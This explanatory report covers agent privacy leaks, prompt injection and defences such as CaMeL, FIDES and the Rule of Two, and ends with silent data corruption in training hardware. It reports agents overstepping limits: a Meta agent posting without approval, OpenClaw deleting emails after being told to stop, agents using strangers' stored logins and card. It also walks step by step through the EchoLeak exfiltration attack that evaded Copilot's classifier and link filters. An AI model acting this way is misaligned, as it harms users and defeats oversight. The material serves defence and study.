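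Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it operated the applications through their normal screens. It leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or entry. In one of those six, a user said that Nora had asked for a status update and told the agent to send her what remained on the to-do list. The agent sent all twelve items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. A careful human assistant would probably have left out the item about the vet, but the request was ambiguous, and another assistant might have read it the same way the agent did.

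The newest models still have this problem. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, on 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The table shows seven of these combinations.

| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
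| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Whether Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked depended partly on the task. If it had an independent 32.5 percent chance of leaking in every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once in five runs on 86 percent of the tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). It did so on only 46.0 percent, because it leaked repeatedly on some tasks and never on others.

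These rates are all far higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the requests to make oversharing more tempting, without asking for the protected information outright, and kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked information. In their main example, GPT-6 Astra told a hiring manager about an applicant's criminal record. The request had asked for the source's own wording on anything "that affects where someone stands", which arguably includes an unfinished background check.

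Agents were best at protecting obviously sensitive information. On average they leaked 17.1 percent of credit-card details and 29.4 percent of US social security numbers, compared with 76.5 percent of booking details and 84.7 percent of personal preferences. Some of this difference may come from the benchmark's rules about what agents should protect. In a sample of 50 tasks, a human checker agreed with 94.3 percent of the labels marking information as protected, but thought it was appropriate to share some of a guest's preferences with hotel staff.

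Guo and colleagues' method offers a hint about how models' answers compare with their conduct, although the study wasn't designed to test this. Before an item entered the benchmark, a language model had to judge its disclosure improper nine times, three times each in the role of a person with strict, moderate or relaxed views on privacy. A model could therefore recognise these disclosures as wrong when asked, yet newer models still made many of them while working. This is weaker evidence than the 2024 comparison because one model judged the disclosures and others did the tasks.

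Group conversations are even harder, because a message has to be appropriate for everyone who reads it. *PrivacyFlow* cites Ruzzetti and colleagues (2026), who found that assistants leak substantially more in groups.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the best-documented incident of this kind, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer gave the question to an in-house AI agent for analysis, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

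According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could open company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest level of severity.

The agent did not change any permissions or send anyone the data. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson also said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had done further checks, and that "no user data was mishandled".

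That is a fair account of who exposed the data, but it omits the agent's error of sharing its analysis too widely. The Verge reports that only the engineer who had requested the analysis should have seen it. Had it gone to him alone, he might have noticed the mistake in it before anyone used it. An employee told The Information that other security problems also made the incident more severe, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

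### When users share an agent's memory

Many agents save notes from earlier sessions. When a new request arrives, the software searches for related notes and adds them to the context window. If a team shares one agent and one store of notes, what the agent wrote down for one person can turn up in its work for another. The second person may receive private information, or get a wrong answer because the agent applies a colleague's preferences to their question.

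Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the second problem in *No Attacker Needed*. In their example, a user of a hospital database asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that they mean the past 12 months. The agent saves that definition. When another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of the correct answer, 0.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three related tasks for a later user. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could do all these tasks correctly without the earlier notes. The researchers also tried having a language model remove personal conventions from each note before the software saved it.

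| Data | Later runs the notes changed | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| eICU, hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| Slack, a simulated workplace chat | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well in chat, where the convention existed only as text. The hospital agent also saved the code it wrote, and cleaning did not remove the convention from that code. With the eICU data and no cleaning, 98 percent of the failures were wrong answers and 2 percent were missing answers, so users would rarely have noticed the failures. Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, so their percentages measure how often such a conflict does damage, but not how often one arises in a real team.

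In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins by 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7 percent of the applications that a task required, the software retrieved notes that included another user's login. The agents hardly ever used these logins. DeepSeek Flash, for example, used one in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

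The danger arose when the user's own login was missing and the memory presented a stranger's login as the user's. In that test, seven models acted in the stranger's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. So and colleagues split the probability of harm into three factors:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change to the account, given use)

Every run in this test exposed a stranger's login, so the first factor was 1. DeepSeek used the login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the stranger's account in 10 of those 31. The probability of harm was therefore 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29 percent. In the natural test, the first factor was also high, but the second was close to zero. Counting exposures alone would have made the two tests look almost equally dangerous.

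The simulation's own checks missed some of these errors. In 29 runs across three of the models, the simulation counted the task as completed even though the model was logged in as someone else. In one run, DeepSeek used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for.

When each note named the owner of the login, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was accurate. Much of the misuse came back if the note named the wrong owner, so the software should take the name from the user's authenticated session.

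Labelling each note with its owner still leaves the model to decide what to share. Keeping separate stores, or having a program check who owns each note, takes that decision away from the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that each of these measures blocked the leaks a pooled memory had caused in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. OpenAI added similar ownership checks to its cache after the ChatGPT fault of 2023.

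Separate stores also remove the benefit of shared memory, and knowing who owns a note is not enough to decide whether colleagues may share it. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) labelled information in shared systems by whether the task needed it and which users could see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models could not reliably apply both criteria.

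### Giving the agent less data

*AirGapAgent* (2024) describes a design with two language models. The first reads the user's data and the task, and selects the facts the task requires. The second communicates with the outside world and receives only those facts, so it can't disclose the rest of the data. For Ana's message to her manager, the second model would receive the date of her absence but not the diagnosis.

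The design scored about 90 percent on both usefulness and privacy with made-up user profiles, and it held up when an outsider tried to talk the agent into revealing more. However, the first model has to make the same judgement that agents so often get wrong, and *AirGapAgent* leaves open whether it can offer meaningful guarantees. The first model also has to know in advance what the task requires. If it leaves out something necessary, the second model must fail or ask for more.

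Telling an agent to use as little data as possible is a weaker protection, because the agent can still reach the rest of the data. *GapLeak* (2026) examines agents that look for missing information in sources they have no authority to use. The websites they are working on manipulate them into disclosing what they find. Instructions to use less data only partly reduced disclosure, and agents completed fewer tasks.

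### Making the agent consider the recipient

Goel and Gurevych tested three sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One required the agent to name the recipient, and the norms that applied to that person, before writing anything. Average engaged leakage fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent. Better privacy did not make the messages less useful in this experiment, as the share with all the required information rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent.

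This worked much better than the general privacy instruction had with GPT-4 in 2024. The models and cases differ, but it makes sense that a specific step would help more than a general request, because it raises the privacy question just before the model acts. In scenarios designed to cause leaks, about one message in six still contained one.

A separate model that removed private details from the finished message reduced leakage across all scenarios from 37.7 to 10.2 percent, but the share of messages with all the required information also fell, from 63.3 to 22.5 percent. The filter had no information about the task, so it deleted necessary facts along with private ones.

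Training probably matters too. In the *AgentCIScope* results, GPT-6 Astra leaked information on 36.9 percent of tasks and Kimi K3 on 88.4 percent with the same agent software. This suggests a difference between the models, but the results don't show which part of their training caused it.

An ordinary program can check recipients more predictably than a model can. It can stop an email to an address outside the company, or compare a transcript's recipients with the people who were still on the call. But Ana's manager is a normal recipient for her emails, so checking only the address would let her diagnosis through. To stop it, the program would also need to track where each fact came from. A technique called information flow control aims to do this by labelling data and restricting where data with each label may go.

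### Asking the user first

Many agents can ask for approval before they send or delete anything, but the model may not follow this rule if it is only an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, and told it to confirm before acting. Privacy Guides reports that it started deleting them anyway and continued after she told it several times to stop. She had to run to her computer to stop it. A mail program that blocks deleting and sending until the user clicks a button would not rely on the model to follow instructions.

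A common objection to requiring human approval is that people click the button without reading. Microsoft's red team succeeded in wearing reviewers down, which gives this objection some support for deliberate attacks, but not for an agent's ordinary requests. At Meta, an employee who knew he was dealing with a bot still followed its advice without checking it enough.

Even a conscientious user may miss a leak of this kind, because everything in the message can be true and relevant to somebody. Anyone approving the to-do list for Nora would have had to consider whether she should see each of its twelve correct items. A confirmation window could make this easier by showing the recipient's name next to any personal details. If it appeared only when a message contained such details, users would have more patience for each interruption, but the software would have to recognise those details reliably,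 and agents in the *AgentCIScope* tests were worst at protecting everyday personal details.

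## Hidden instructions that make an assistant send data out

An attacker can get an assistant to disclose data by putting instructions into something it will read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The assistant's user is usually the victim, unlike in jailbreaking, where users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Microsoft's red team used prompt injection against an email assistant in 2025.

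### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form field, such as the surname field, and badly written software runs it as part of its own query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the surname to the database separately, so the database never treats the surname as code.

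A language model does not keep instructions separate from the data it reads. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model less likely to follow those commands.

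Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users sometimes want those instructions followed, such as when they ask an agent to work through the to-do list in an email.

### The three conditions for theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
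- a way to send data out

An email assistant can leak data without any other tools, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. Less obviously, an attacker can have the assistant write stolen text into the address of an image on a website. When a program loads the image, it sends the site the full address, including the stolen text. A link can carry text in the same way, but sends it only when the user clicks.

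Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, and writes that vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data was sent out. That protects the data, but the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. Users can also bring the three conditions together by connecting tools from different suppliers. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, met all three by itself because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

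### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in detail. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The attacker sent an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the instructions read like a request to a human colleague and got past it.
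2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for related material and put the attacker's email into the context window along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed external links, but its filter did not recognise this way of writing them.
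4. The employee's software displayed the answer and automatically tried to load the image. A security rule blocked images from unknown sites, so the attacker had routed the address through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed.
5. The Microsoft service requested the image from the attacker's server, which received the stolen details as part of the address.

The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen, at most, a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the instructions had come from. Copilot had permission to read the internal documents, and such software normally loads images.

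Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the attack in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no use of the attack against customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused actual data theft from an AI product. That is debatable, because the theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Willison's list includes many earlier demonstrations.

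A related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research would have been even harder to notice. Deep Research is an agent that browses the web, and users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. The attack used an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request would not necessarily have appeared in the user's browser or their employer's monitoring software. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

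### How often attacks succeed on current models

The best recent results come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's comparison of models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

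| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. If that rate held for ordinary email, an attacker who wrote to a million users would succeed about 2,000 times.

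An attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, while at least one attack succeeded 33.6 percent of the time in ten attempts and 63 percent of the time in a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would be 99 percent. It was probably lower because some test cases resisted every attempt, while others failed within a few.

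Whether hidden instructions succeed depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 percent.

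VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on single attempts in a coding environment, and 2.09 percent with safeguards. In a web browser, the rate was 31 percent before safeguards. Attackers and test cases may have changed between system cards, so these figures don't show whether Opus 4.8 was better or worse than Opus 4.6.

Opus 5 did much better in the browser, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Anthropic was testing its own model in its own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

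### Attackers who adapt

Developers train models and detectors on known attacks, and often test them on similar ones. A real attacker can reword a failed attack and try again, and needs to succeed only once. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks in this way to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

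Willison considers a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure because attackers will look for the other 5 percent. He is right about determined attackers who can make many attempts. A detector can still be worth having because it stops careless attackers and makes the rest work harder, but a company can't rely on it to protect data whose theft would be a disaster.

### CaMeL

Another approach is to assume that outside text will sometimes manipulate a model and limit what can happen when it does. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in CaMeL, published in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their main example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document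 he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes.

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out these steps. It calls the tools itself.
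3. When a step involves understanding the notes, the interpreter passes them to the reading model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the contents.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call.

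A hidden command in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model writes the plan without seeing the notes. But the command could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. With Willison's original design, the assistant would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the email or asks the user.

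Separating reading from planning can also improve privacy. Reading is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own device could do it, and the company that runs the planning model would never receive the notes.

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that some requirements concern the whole task, such as a rule that an agent must close or escalate every security incident it opens. A plan may also run for a long time before it fails because it lacks an approval.

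Their extension checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of all the states it could pass through, then uses an existing verification program to search this map for violations. One of its rules is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every possible path", and a value is tainted if it depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have influenced. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

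### FIDES and information flow control

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that uses the same division between planning and reading. Both systems rely on information flow control, the 1970s labelling technique mentioned in the previous section.

Each label in FIDES marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and as public (L, for low confidentiality) or confidential (H, for high). When the system computes a result from several pieces of data, the result takes the lowest trust and the strictest confidentiality among them.

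Suppose an agent adds up the salaries in a confidential company file and converts the total into dollars with an exchange rate from a web page:

| | Trust | Confidentiality | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | T | H | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Exchange rate from the web page | U | L | Anyone |
| Total in dollars | U | H | Ana, Ben, Carla |

In the notation of Costa and colleagues, where ⊔ combines two labels, this is

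(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The total is confidential because it reveals something about the salaries, and untrusted because whoever controls the web page can change it. Its list of readers contains only people who may read both inputs.

Before a tool call, the system applies rules to these labels. The trusted-action rule allows an important action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows the agent to send data only to recipients who may all read it. Emailing the total to an outside address breaks the permitted-flow rule. It also breaks the trusted-action rule if the policy requires the message to be trusted. The permitted-flow rule would allow the agent to send Ben the total, although the exchange rate used in it might be false.

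If the planning model read the web page, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open a variable when it can't continue otherwise. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and the system blocks many later actions.

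A compromise is to restrict the reading model to yes-or-no answers. If a user wants the agent to add any meeting requests in her inbox to her calendar, the planning model can have the reading model answer only whether there are any. An attacker who controls an email can influence that answer but can't put new instructions into a yes or no, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

### How many tasks agents still complete

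Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

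| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average over the four settings, the ordinary agent without protection completed 84 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent for FIDES with checks. FIDES blocked many of the failed tasks by design. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent when an outsider could have written the file. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it did not need. A better model helps with such mistakes, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

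In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30 percent of tasks, which is less than the GPT-4o results suggest. They also argue that it is unrealistic to compare these defences with an unprotected agent that completes every task without asking, because real agents usually ask a person to approve important actions.

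Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals needed by agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every important action completed 24.3 percent of the tasks without any approval. FIDES, which asked only when an action failed a policy check, completed 50.1 percent without any. Over all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals and FIDES needed 18.8.

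A newer agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1 percent of tasks without approval. Its planning model is given the policies, so it can avoid actions that would violate them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action.

Prudentia also withstood every attack in WASP, a test of agents that use websites. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent and needed no approvals. However, WASP has only two kinds of ordinary task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and an agent can do both without reading what strangers have written. The AgentDojo results better show how much these defences hinder office work.

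### What these defences do not cover

The guarantees cover where data goes and which actions an agent takes, not whether the content is true. An attacker can still put false information in an email, or make the model that reads it return an empty summary. The agent then does what the user asked but gives her a wrong answer. A policy can require trusted inputs for a payment, but a user who wants a summary of her incoming mail has to accept untrusted text.

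The system also can't correct a bad policy or a wrong label. If someone marks a confidential file as public, the interpreter will let the agent send it anywhere. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Information flow control can prevent some of the accidental disclosures in the previous section if the policy is strict enough. Suppose Ana's diagnosis is in her own calendar, which counts as trusted, and she asks her assistant to write to her manager. On its own, the permitted-flow rule would stop an email that draws on the diagnosis, because her manager isn't permitted to read it. But Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the call satisfies either rule, so that users can deliberately share confidential information.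 Ana's request is trusted, so the email would go out. A stricter policy that always enforced the permitted-flow rule might also block a harmless message about her absence, because anything the model writes after reading the diagnosis inherits the diagnosis's label.

Approval fatigue is another weakness, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject every harmful action the system asks them about. Fewer questions should make people more attentive, but the experiments did not test this with real users. An attacker might also influence what the approval window displays.

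Both systems trust the user's request and the tool descriptions, so they don't protect against a malicious plug-in. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may also be able to infer something about confidential data. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't hide the timing and packet sizes that eavesdroppers can use.

### The Rule of Two and protections in current products

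A simpler approach is to restrict what an agent may do within one session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule is based on Willison's three conditions, but its last property also covers actions such as deleting files, so the rule applies to sabotage as well as theft. An agent that has all three properties needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

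In Meta's example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before opening internal systems.

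Developers can apply the Rule of Two without building an interpreter or labelling every piece of data, but it is less precise because it applies the same restrictions to a whole session. CaMeL can let an assistant read a stranger's email and still write to a known colleague, as long as the policy allows that flow of data. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant that handles all incoming mail must restrict whom it writes to or wait for approval. Meta concedes that people may approve warnings blindly, and that the rule does not fit agents that work in the background with nobody available to ask.

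Products on the market rely heavily on user approval and sandboxes. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read data on its own but asks the user before making other tool calls. A sandbox limits which files and programs an agent can reach. The security company Sophos reports that the agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, but users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

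A sandbox contains damage to the computer, but it may not stop data theft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has permission to send email. A hidden instruction can make the agent put confidential data in a plausible message, and the sandbox won't block it.

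## Processors that return wrong results without an error

Defences against leaks and hidden instructions depend on processors that calculate correctly. A defective processor can multiply two numbers, return the wrong product and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can damage a language model's parameters during training without stopping the run, and the developers may spend weeks looking for a bug in their own software.

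### Why memory protection misses bad arithmetic

Data centres protect memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The hardware stores a few extra bits calculated from each number, and when it reads the number back, it checks whether the two still match. The most common codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026).

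These codes protect only stored numbers, so they don't catch errors in the arithmetic that produces them. If a faulty circuit adds 2 and 3 and gets 7, the hardware calculates the extra bits for 7, and the wrong sum then passes every memory check.

Two papers from 2021 made the problem widely known. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, described "mercurial" cores, individual processing units that occasionally miscalculate but otherwise seem to work normally. It reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* reported that Facebook, now Meta, had been investigating the problem since 2018 and had identified hundreds of faulty processors. Facebook found that the same chips repeated their errors, whereas engineers had often blamed such errors on radiation, which flips bits at random.

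Manufacturers test chips before selling them, but at least ten times as many defective chips pass these tests as industry targets allow, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025).

### How often it happens in large training runs

Most AI training runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. In 2024, Meta reported that silent data corruption had interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model six times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated in its first Gemini report, from December 2023, that silent data corruption occurred every week or two on its own AI processors, called TPUs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures.

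Meta's and Google's figures are hard to compare. Meta counted interruptions, so its figure leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed. According to the online reference page *Silent data corruption*, Google did not explain exactly how it detected its events or whether it could detect small errors as well as large ones.

### What one wrong bit does to a number

Developers usually train language models with a 16-bit number format called bf16. It has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number *f*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

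(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*/128)

The format stores 1.0 as 0 01111111 0000000, so *e* is 127 and *f* is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes *f* to 1 and the value to 1 + 1/128, or about 1.0078. For 0.5, *e* is 126. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which raises *e* to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

| Number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Lowest fraction bit | 1.0078 |
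| 1.0 | Sign bit | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.0 | Top exponent bit | infinity |

### Errors that vanish, persist or spread

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The machines then combine their gradients and update the parameters.

Rounding can remove a small error. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding an erroneous 0.5 to 256 still gives 256. An error that reaches the model's parameters persists, because every later training step starts from them. Errors can also spread between machines. If one machine contributes a wrong gradient, the combined gradient is wrong too, and every machine applies it.

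Altenbernd and colleagues studied this by flipping chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while they trained small Llama-type models on one GPU. In their first experiment, they flipped bits in about one training step in ten. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect on the model's loss after 1,000 steps. Flipping either of two middle exponent bits, which multiplies or divides a number by 256 or 65,536, made the loss worse. Flipping any of the top three exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), and nearly every calculation that uses a NaN also returns NaN.

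Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The length of the gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs. Developers routinely scale down any gradient longer than a set limit, and this prevented most of the damage. But if the length is infinite, the scaling factor, which is the limit divided by the length, becomes zero and the whole gradient disappears. In a large cluster, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step's work by thousands of others, although Altenbernd and colleagues tested only one GPU.

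The researchers also tested software that detects sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates and repeats the steps where they occur. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the faults raised the loss from 3.26 to 3.34. Repeating the steps brought it back to 3.26 and slowed training by about 1 percent. Without the repeats, each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers switched the faults off whenever a step was repeated, so they did not test the method on a GPU that keeps producing the same error.

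Their faults were also simpler and far more frequent than real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU in detail, and its fault patterns include several bits flipping at once and related errors in neighbouring calculations. In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), another simulation study, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues found that training tolerated infrequent faults, but that even moderate rates of faults in some circuits and number formats could ruin it.

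### Healthy and defective machines side by side

Ma and colleagues used real defective hardware. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that made all healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the hardware.

Errors accumulate, so the researchers measured them at three levels:

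| Level | What the researchers corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a layer | Each wrong result, before the next calculation | 12 of the 15 machines made errors; on the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong |
| One training step | The parameters, after every step | The error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's length |
| A whole training run | Nothing | The loss looked the same, but the parameters drifted away from the healthy model's |

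The parameters drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that hardware errors mainly start the drift, and the ordinary dynamics of training then widen it. This drift does not necessarily make the model worse. When they fine-tuned a model to answer multiple-choice questions, the defective machines generally changed no more of its answers than shuffling the training data did.

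One machine was a serious exception. The loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model answered none of the questions in a reading test correctly. The model fine-tuned on the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent, and the original model had scored 56.3 percent before any fine-tuning. On mathematics questions, the defective machine's result was nearly as good as the healthy machine's.

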